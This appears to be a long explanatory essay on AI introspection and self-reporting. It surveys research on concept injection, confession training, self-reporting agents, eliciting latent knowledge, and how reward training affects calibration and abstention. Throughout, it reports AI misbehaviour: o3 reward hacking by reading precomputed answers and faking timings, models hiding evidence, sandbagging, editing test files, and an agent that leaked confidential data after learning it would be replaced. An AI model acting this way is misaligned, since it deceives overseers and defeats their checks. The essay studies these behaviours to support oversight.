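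A more sceptical account is that steering merely makes a model less sure of any answer. *Introspection or entropy?* tested this on 14 open-weight models. Lindsey had checked that injections didn't make Claude answer "yes" to unrelated questions, but this check could miss a general push towards "yes". Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −12 for "Is the Earth flat?" and −3 for the question about injected thoughts, and that steering adds 3 to both. The probability of "yes" then rises from 0.0006% to 0.01% for the first question, a change too small to notice, and from 5% to 50% for the second.

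Injections moved the answers to the two kinds of question by about the same amount in log-odds on average, usually towards uncertainty. The models were also no more likely to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The average was near zero partly because large effects in favour of introspection in some models offset large effects against it in others. A model that detected injections without knowing their content would also fail the test with mismatched concepts. In the two larger models that Lederman and Mahowald studied, injections in the middle layers made "yes" relatively less likely on plain factual questions, although general uncertainty should have made it more likely. Increased uncertainty may therefore explain the results in some models but not all.

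In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked models which of nine sentences they had altered, instead of asking yes-or-no questions. At one setting, the pretrained OLMo 3 32B model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. This task doesn't require the training after pretraining that Macar and colleagues found necessary for reliable yes-or-no reports. However, making the injection at a different layer cut the model's accuracy to 37.7%.

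The question is also easier than it sounds. A simple probe reading the activations at the end of the prompt was right 99.1% of the time. Even in networks with random, untrained weights, a probe could identify the altered sentence 31.5% of the time under a strong injection, compared with 11.5% without one. The disturbance spreads through any network of this design, and the model only has to learn to detect it. A model that can detect the disturbance may still have no access to its reasons for an answer.

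### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Another test of privileged access compares a model with an outside observer. In 2024, Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character. They trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. When the researchers changed how the first model behaved, its predictions tended to match the new behaviour, even though they hadn't trained it to predict that behaviour.

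This is good evidence of privileged access in a narrow setting. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' summary, reports that models struggled to predict long outputs such as stories, and that the skill didn't carry over to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could make these predictions by internally simulating its answer and reading off the result. The model would not be monitoring itself, and an overseer could get the same information by letting it answer.

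*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, counts a process as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to someone else that uses the same amount of computation or less. They applied this definition to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and found that models could appear to introspect on it under a looser definition while failing to meet theirs. An earlier study by Siyuan Song and colleagues found that language models' answers about grammar predicted their own word probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

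Their definition suits an overseer, who needs to know whether asking the model is better than the alternatives. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, asking the model was no better than training a probe, at least for someone who could read the activations and had a few hundred labelled trials to train it on.

A closer match to what overseers want is a report on what drives a model's decisions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a certain amount about a washing machine's noise and a different amount about its price. The training rewarded only the right choices and never stated these weights. The researchers then asked the model to state them, and compared its answers with the weights that its choices implied:

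| Training stage | Correlation of its choices with the intended weights | Correlation of its reports with its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the first stage, the model made mostly suitable choices but could report little about why. Accurate reports emerged later without training on them, but not in the smaller models of the same family. Two of those smaller models ended up reporting weights that were negatively correlated with their own choices.

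Atkinson and colleagues traced the change to the new information moving to earlier layers as training continued, where the parts of the network that produce the report could probably use it. They then built 32 pairs of models and measured how much each component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had a similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. An overseer might one day use such a measure to check whether a report draws on the same information as the decision, even when nobody can verify the report's content. But all the accurate models came from one parent model and all the inaccurate ones from another, so the measure may partly reflect differences between the parents.

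### What an overseer can infer from a report

If a model of this kind reports something unusual in its processing, an overseer has a reason to investigate. The report is much weaker evidence of what the unusual thing is, since the model may name "apple" whatever the cause. It is also weak evidence of tampering with the network, because an odd prompt can produce the same report. The model's descriptions of how the injection feels deserve no weight, because none of these experiments can check them.

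A model's failure to report an injection is even less informative. Suppose a model reports 20% of the injections that occur. If an overseer starts with a 50% estimate that an injection occurred, the model's denial lowers that estimate only to about 45%. The value of a positive report depends on the false alarm rate, which could still be as high as about 3% even if 100 trials produced no false alarms.

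| Chance of an injection before asking | After "no" | After "yes", if false alarms are 0.1% | After "yes", if false alarms are 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 99.5% | 87% |
| 10% | 8% | 96% | 43% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 67% | 6% |

Better elicitation would help. At the rates Macar and colleagues measured after removing the refusal direction, a model's denial would lower the chance that the denied state is present from 50% to 28%. An overseer who can read the activations could also look for the signal in the middle layers, before the network suppresses it. Either method needs testing on the particular model, because the same prompt affected Qwen and Llama so differently.

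All these figures come from tests with artificial injections, mostly of everyday words, at settings the researchers chose because they worked. A hidden goal or a plan to deceive would arise from the network's ordinary computation and might not seem unusual to the model. An overseer therefore can't treat "I notice nothing wrong" as evidence that a model has no such plan. A model that can detect steering might also notice when overseers steer it as part of a test, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn against relying on methods that assume it won't.

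In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran many of these experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the evidence "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models. The strongest candidates for real introspection are closed models that only their developers can examine, so Shiller says it is up to those companies to show that their models are different. Until they do, overseers outside the companies cannot independently check whether a leading model's reports about its internal states are more accurate than guesses.

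## Asking a system to report its own misconduct

Only someone who can read or alter a model's activations can check its report of an injected concept. Misconduct usually leaves traces that more people can see. For example, if an agent admits that it edited a test file, an overseer can inspect the file.

### From "am I right?" to "did I break the rules?"

A confidence estimate predicts whether work will succeed, while a report of misconduct compares what the system did with a rule. A system can therefore be confident of success and still have misconduct to report. For example, an agent that deletes the hardest tests can be almost certain that its code will pass. It can also have enough information to recognise that it has cheated, because its earlier steps are still in the conversation and its training text contains plenty of material about what counts as cheating.

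An agent may not volunteer its own misconduct. The task may not ask for it, and if the score depends only on the tests, admitting it doesn't raise the score. Whoever set the task may also have told it to keep quiet. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a test in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some of its systems had concealed information or bypassed restrictions during testing.

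### Models that recognise their own cheating

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found many cases of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already calculated, then returned that answer. The program also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

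METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its reward hacking was what the user wanted, so asking it directly would not have revealed those cases.

Recognising the problem did little to prevent it. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. When the prompt presented that task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. It wasn't especially secretive, and often explained the trick in its code comments. A single question about the chip program would have revealed cheating that an overseer could not have seen from the score alone.

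### Describing habits learned in training

An agent can answer a question about its last action by rereading the conversation, but a habit acquired in training may leave no record there. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code or make risky decisions. The models could later describe the behaviour, although the examples never did.

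Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied a broader change. Training a model on wrong trivia answers or insecure code can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 this way, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest. With 0 as the best rating and 1 as the worst, the average rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training, then fell to 0.19 after the retraining.

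The models' actual behaviour didn't recover as fully as the self-ratings suggest:

| Model and stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, after bad training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia, after retraining | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code, after bad training | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code, after retraining | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The two columns aren't on quite the same scale, because measured harmfulness uses the worst of ten answers to each question. But in the trivia models, harmfulness fell by about 39% while the self-rating fell by about 77%. An overseer who used the self-rating to decide whether the repair had worked would have stopped too early. The high ratings also don't necessarily show that the models were drawing on knowledge of their own habits, because a model that has learned to give objectionable answers may call itself evil as one more objectionable answer.

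### Training a model to admit things

If a model has information but denies it, the denial may be easier to change than what the model knows. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each exchange, the model answered a question and was then asked whether its answer was true. Half of the first answers were wrong, but the model always answered the follow-up truthfully.

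The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on much longer tasks, in which it had a hidden objective as well as the user's. In one task, the model booked travel for conference visitors, with instructions to use only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more, and to keep this confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and almost never claimed one that didn't exist. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of admissions that are true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

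Admitting a mistake about school chemistry surprisingly carried over to admitting a secret plan, though the model could read the hidden objective in its prompt. Li and colleagues found that the model disclosed its objective whether or not it had achieved it, which suggests that it was reporting its instructions more than its conduct. A goal learned in training would be a harder test. Questions about whether the model had caused harm also worked less well than questions about a hidden objective.

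The training didn't make the model behave better, since the model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that models trained this way also make more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training set, which is understandable given that half of the examples contain a wrong answer.

### How confessions work

OpenAI's confessions, which Manas Joglekar and colleagues presented in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* in December 2025, avoid teaching the model to make mistakes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

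1. The model answers the user. A reward based on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety applies to this answer.
2. A system message asks for a report on the answer. The model lists every instruction and constraint that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any doubts or judgment calls.
3. A separate judge model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. It doesn't need to be given the truth about whether the answer complied.
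4. The judge's score counts only towards the report. It can neither raise nor lower the reward for the answer.

In OpenAI's confession training, a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets the reward for honesty. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used this procedure 25% of the time, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

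In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length. In its confession, it reported failing to meet the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that fools the judge in its answer might still be honest in its report. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem properly and a 50% chance of getting a fake solution past the judge, so cheating has a higher expected reward. A false denial in the report might also get past the judge half the time. But the model can point to exactly where it cheated, and a judge can check one specific admission much more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. If the judge accepts a true admission more than 50% of the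 time, admitting the cheat has a higher expected reward than denying it.

OpenAI tested this on word-count tasks by using a weak judge that was bad at counting to score both the model's answers and its reports. As training went on, the model fooled the judge more often with its answers, but its reports became more accurate, until it reported nearly every failure.

### How often confessions miss

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not of violations, so the share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 11% if it broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an independent summary, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11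 of the 12 evaluations.

OpenAI attributes almost all of the misses to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model was being honest, but confessions will still miss some misconduct, since a model that misreads a rule when answering will misread it again when confessing. The tests also tempted the model to misbehave in its answers but gave it little reason to lie in its confessions, so they are weak evidence about a model that has a reason to hide its misconduct.

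Barak and colleagues compared a model's reports from before and after a later, somewhat improved training run. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to report plainly that it had failed a requirement. The exception was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model had received a notice that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and after training it was less likely to confess fully. Most of these failures were borderline cases in which it admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason. An overseer needs that reason to distinguish sandbagging from ignorance.

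A confession also follows a fixed form, so it may leave out anything the form doesn't cover. A reasoning model's written working, or chain of thought, isn't limited in this way. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitor confessions in place of the chain of thought, the monitor often did worse, although on some tests the confessions helped. But confessions work even when the model writes no reasoning.

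OpenAI called the method a proof of concept. In January 2026 Barak and colleagues were still planning larger tests, so these results don't show how well confessions would work in a released product.

### Reporting during the act

A confession comes after the answer, which is too late if the agent has already sent the company's files to a competitor. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report misbehaviour while they act. They had agents pursue a secret side task in 45 artificial settings. They inserted a call to a tool named report_scheming() next to each step that served the secret task, and fine-tuned the agents on about 400 pairs of examples. They aimed to make the call an automatic response to covert misbehaviour, not to make the agent honest in general.

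They measured how often an agent completed its secret task undetected in 15 new settings:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The agents almost never reported misconduct during innocent work, which matters a great deal when misconduct is rare. A separate GPT-4.1 monitor, set to flag 5% of innocent runs, missed between 38% and 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. The agents' reports were most useful when each step looked normal, as when an agent kept choosing one airline's expensive flights. The monitor did as well or better when a single step, such as downloading malware, revealed the attack.

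Most of these agents misbehaved because the researchers had told them to. Lee and colleagues also tested an agent that had no such instructions. While managing a company's email, it discovered that an executive wanted to replace it. In one run it forwarded confidential information to a competitor and also called report_scheming(). Encouragingly, reporting improved in these scenarios as the researchers added training examples, but an agent can only report what it recognises as covert misbehaviour.

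### Models trained to deny it

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to hide a behaviour. They made hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B and gave each a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make any copy it was added to describe its own habit.

The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have concerning behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 correctly described their behaviour at least once. An overseer wouldn't know which description to believe, so a more realistic measure is how often an automated investigator's ten guesses included the right behaviour. They did 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

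The adapter was better at finding individual behaviours than the goal behind them. One model had learned dozens of behaviours that raised its score from a reward model. It reported 2 of 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never reported that it was trying to raise its score. The adapter's reports mentioned something like sandbagging 33% of the time for two models that researchers had trained to sandbag, and 15.8% of the time for comparable models that didn't sandbag, so a single such report is weak evidence.

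### When the judge can't check

Each of these methods needs a person or model to label or score the reports in training, and that labeler can reward only what it can check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the resulting problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the AI must represent this somewhere to predict the image correctly. The designers train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

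Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" converts what the AI has worked out into human language. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The same thing could happen with reports of misconduct. Suppose a judge reads the log of an agent's commands, and training rewards the agent for a report that the judge accepts:

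| What the agent did | Honest report | Report that predicts the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training: fixed the bug properly | No violation | No violation |
| Training: edited the test file, as the log shows | Violation | Violation |
| Later: sent out customer data through a tool that keeps no log | Violation | No violation |

After 1,000 training cases like the first two rows, both kinds of reporter have 1,000 points, so the scores don't favour the honest one. If ten of those cases are instead like the third row, and the judge rejects the honest report as unsupported each time, the honest reporter scores 990 and the other still scores 1,000. Christiano and colleagues likewise observe that whenever the person who labels the data is mistaken, training favours the reporter that copies the mistake.

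Confessions can partly make up for a judge's difficulty in finding violations, because the agent can show the judge where to look. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 if the judge accepts its report and 0 otherwise. If the judge would find a certain kind of violation unaided 20% of the time and accepts 95% of true admissions of it, admitting the violation earns 0.95 on average and keeping quiet earns 0.80. For a subtler violation, the judge might find 2% unaided and accept 90% of true admissions, because some are hard to follow. Admitting it then earns 0.90 on average and keeping quiet earns 0.98, so the agent does better by hiding it. A stronger judge or a heavier penalty for omissions would help, but only with violations the judge can sometimes detect.

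Researchers have looked for ways to favour the honest reporter without checking its answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals from a contest. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the AI's internal state even when the video is the same, since the human simulator's answers depend only on the video. But this would also reward a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. The center also describes counterexamples to the other main approaches.

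These are worst cases by design. Christiano and colleagues count a method as a failure if they can describe any plausible system that defeats it, and they don't estimate how likely such a system is. The experiments suggest that current models often do better. Li and colleagues rewarded only admissions about simple facts, and the model also admitted things that no example had covered. A language model has already learned from its training text what an honest account looks like, so a little more training may strengthen that knowledge rather than teach it from scratch to predict the judge. But the researchers could measure whether the honesty carried over only because they knew the hidden objective, and nobody can measure that where the answer can't be checked.

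### Reuse, or something new?

o3's answers to METR are the clearest case of reuse. Nobody built a misconduct detector, and a plain question was enough. In the other methods, the knowledge seems to come from the existing model and the willingness to report it from new training. Shenoy and colleagues found a pattern that fits this in Qwen3 models of three sizes. Without an adapter, the models described their trained habits less than 10% of the time, whatever their size. With one, the rate rose from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in the largest. The larger models apparently held more usable information about themselves, but it took an added component to get it out. The adapter could also be working like a probe that produces sentences, in which case the model may never have had any use for the information itself.

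An agent may need to check for errors to finish a task, but it doesn't need to report its own misconduct. This difference affects how far an overseer can rely on the reports, so the developer has to test them separately and keep training the agent to make them.

Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model has the same weights as the model that gave the answer and can draw on the same activations, including reasoning it never wrote down. They had not yet tested whether this makes its confessions more accurate. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's. If the two were equally accurate, an overseer could have a different model write the report instead of depending on the one under suspicion.

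## What training for performance teaches a self-monitor to notice

OpenAI had to reward its model separately for honest confessions, because admitting misconduct doesn't help a model score well on its task. Any self-monitor trained only on task reward has the same problem, because it learns to predict when the score will drop. This training doesn't teach it to react to misconduct that leaves the score unchanged, and teaches it to treat misconduct that raises the score as progress.

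### The argument in one equation

The critic in actor-critic learning offers the simplest illustration. After each step, training calculates the same error as in the earlier discussion of value estimates, known as the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, s is the situation before the step, and s′ is the situation after it. The discount on later rewards is γ, and the reward for the step itself is r, which for a coding agent is usually 0 until the tests run. A negative δ means the step went worse than the critic expected.

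Suppose an agent earns 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1. V is then the estimated chance of passing. The agent is stuck on a bug, with V(s) = 0.30, and could take any of these steps:

| Step | V(s′) | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second bug by mistake | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Copy users' passwords into a public file | 0.30 | 0 |
| Edit the test file so that the tests pass | 0.98 | +0.68 |

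An overseer who treats a negative δ as a warning will notice only the second bug. An unusually large positive δ might also be worth checking, although an honest breakthrough produces one too. Further training removes this signal. Once the agent regularly edits the tests when it gets stuck, the critic learns that being stuck usually ends in a pass, so V(s) rises towards 0.98 and δ shrinks towards zero.

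The same argument applies to any monitor trained to predict the final score R by penalising the square of its error. In situation s, the best prediction is the average score that follows, E[R | s]. If an honest run and a dishonest one lead to the same average score, the best prediction is the same for both. A larger network or more data brings the monitor closer to this prediction, so neither will make it flag misconduct that leads to a high score.

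Developers can punish tampering only when they catch it. If the scoring system catches it with probability q and then gives a score of 0, the value after tampering is 0.98(1 − q), and δ is negative only if q is above about 0.69. If the score for getting caught is −5 instead, q has to exceed only about 0.11. The critic then warns about tampering, but it does so by predicting whether the agent will get caught. If q is 0.2 and the agent lowers it to 0.05 by deleting the log of its changes, the critic's estimate under the −5 score rises from −0.22 to 0.68, so hiding the evidence produces a δ of +0.90.

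### A thousand coding runs

Consider an agent that completes 1,000 coding tasks. It passes the tests honestly in 850 runs, fails in 100, and passes in the other 50 by tampering with the tests. Its monitor flags 95% of failures and 2% of passes:

| Kind of run | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 850 | 17 | 833 |
| Failure | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Pass by tampering | 50 | 1 | 49 |

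This monitor predicts test results very well, with an AUROC of about 0.97. But an overseer who reads all 113 flagged runs will find only one case of tampering, compared with about six in 113 runs picked at random.

Improving the monitor makes this worse. If it flagged 99% of failures and 0.5% of passes, it would catch only one in 200 tampered runs.

In the earlier example of the leaked passwords, the misconduct had no effect on the score. Here, the misconduct keeps the monitor from flagging runs it would otherwise have caught. If the agent had worked honestly on those 50 tasks and failed, the monitor would have flagged 47 or 48 of them.

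The example assumes that the monitor flags tampered and honest passes at the same rate. A real monitor might flag tampered passes more often than honest ones, particularly if it makes its estimate before the agent cheats.

### A monitor that predicts success

Hathidara trained a self-monitor with success as its explicit target, as described in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026). With each action, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model states its confidence c that it will eventually complete the task. Its reward for this is

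1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the environment counts the task as solved and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

On a simulated shopping site, the AUROC of the agent's confidence was 0.50 before training. After training, it was between 0.82 and 0.88 with six ways of scoring confidence, but only 0.56 without a reward for confidence. So learning to act doesn't seem to produce useful confidence reports on its own. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model trained without that reward gave a readable confidence figure only 56% of the time. Also, its task reward was for repeating the action in a recorded run, not for success.

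Hathidara didn't test what happens when an agent cheats. But if the environment wrongly counts a task as solved, Y is 1, and the training rewards the agent for having been confident.

In live tests on simulated household tasks, the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This suggests looking for tampering among runs that pass after a low first estimate. Suppose the first estimate is low on 80% of the tasks that an agent can't solve honestly and on 10% of the others. In the thousand coding runs, 40 tampered passes and 85 honest ones would then have started with a low estimate, and an overseer could catch most of the tampering by reviewing those 125. But if training continues while the tampering succeeds, a high first estimate becomes accurate for those tasks, and the method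 stops working.

### What happens to calibration

If this argument is right, training will damage, or at least fail to maintain, any form of self-knowledge that the score doesn't reward. Calibration is a good test of this because researchers can measure it before and after each stage of training.

OpenAI published an early example in its 2023 report on GPT-4. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but the match was much worse afterwards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint the report's two calibration charts and explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models.

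Pretraining penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose one of two continuations is right 70% of the time. A model that gives it a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives it 70%. Lowering the penalty therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

Training on human preferences has no such property, because it rewards whichever answer people like better. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate good answers both learned from a proper scoring rule, and they were better calibrated than the version further trained on preferences, which was significantly miscalibrated.

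Some of the damage may come from how people use the finished model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers tested these models only in the chat format, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it.

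Calibration error alone can also be misleading when a model is rewarded for correct answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the AUROC of the trained model's stated confidence was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. We would expect these figures if the model claimed to be almost 100% sure every time, because its calibration error would then roughly equal the 37% of answers it got wrong. On unfamiliar sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

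*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the same effect, in which higher accuracy narrows the gap without making the confidence more informative. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that this kind of training made models more overconfident on maths problems, though they were already poorly calibrated beforehand, with calibration errors above 0.3.

Training after pretraining may not always harm self-monitoring. In their survey of metacognition in language models, Liu and colleagues describe its effect as "not yet well-established". They cite a comparison of Llama 3 models in which chat training only slightly lowered metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′), mostly on science questions. The research on injected concepts also found that preference training can create some abilities to report internal states.

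### Why models stop saying "I don't know"

A vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The chatbot should ask for the weight or explain why it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that call for this kind of response. Some rest on a false premise, some lack essential information, and others have no known answer.

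Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built on. The reasoning models abstained when they should have 24% less often on average. They did worse even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. When the researchers gave one of them more room to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its ability to abstain stayed flat or fell.

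Both reasoning models had learned by imitating reasoning written by other models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task reward. The Tülu 3 models provide a better test because their developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during training on example answers and human preferences, then fell after the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct results. Preference training can therefore improve one form of self-knowledge while damaging another, depending on what people prefer.

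The doubt often remained in the reasoning text even when the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt describing when to abstain also helped models do so, which would be surprising if they had lost the ability altogether. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones vary widely in how often they guess.

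Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to how developers grade answers. By the act-or-ask rule, any guess is worthwhile on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, which scores coding agents by whether their patches pass tests.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

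p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Putting the threshold in the instructions matters, because a model that estimates p well can then do the right thing at every threshold.

This rule discourages guessing, but it doesn't discourage tampering. Suppose the stuck coding agent could also decline the task, and compare the average scores:

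| Choice | 1 for a pass, 0 otherwise | 9-point deduction for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt (30% chance of passing) | 0.30 | −6.00 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the tests (98% chance of passing) | 0.98 | 0.80 |

With the deduction, declining is better than an honest attempt that will probably fail. But tampering is still the best choice, and its lead over the next best option grows from 0.68 to 0.80.

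### Paying for honest confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that reports its true chance p earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. This rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only for calibration, a model could earn full marks by giving answers that it knew to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero.

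The choice of penalty also matters, because with the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, a model can score better by failing on purpose. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

The new reward cut calibration error on the paragraph questions from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy changed only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On maths, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still large at 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the ordinary reward. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. Simply telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered the error on the paragraph questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

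A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, had calibration errors of 0.07 on the paragraph questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones. An overseer who can run a second model could therefore get similar calibration without changing the first model's training, although the classifier's AUROC on unfamiliar questions was lower (0.58 against 0.68).

Developers can also repair calibration afterwards. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), extra training reduced a preference-trained model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024. Training only for calibration pushed the model towards random guessing, with almost no calibration error but 25% accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that reinforcement learning degraded a model's calibration and that later training on example answers restored it.

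Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, aimed for a different kind of honesty. They wanted a model's stated confidence to match its own underlying confidence, which they estimated from how consistently it gave the same answer. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to a question and attaches a confidence to each sentence.
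2. The researchers calculate F, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the estimate from repeated sampling.
3. The model predicts its own F, without seeing the result.
4. The researchers calculate Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)². For responses that are already more faithful than average, they multiply the part of the training signal that rewards faithfulness by 1 + Z.

If the actual F is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.5, Z is 0.91, so the response gets slightly less reinforcement than it would with a perfect prediction. The researchers trained the models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten sets of questions, including maths and science. Faithfulness is scored from 0 to 1:

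| Model | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

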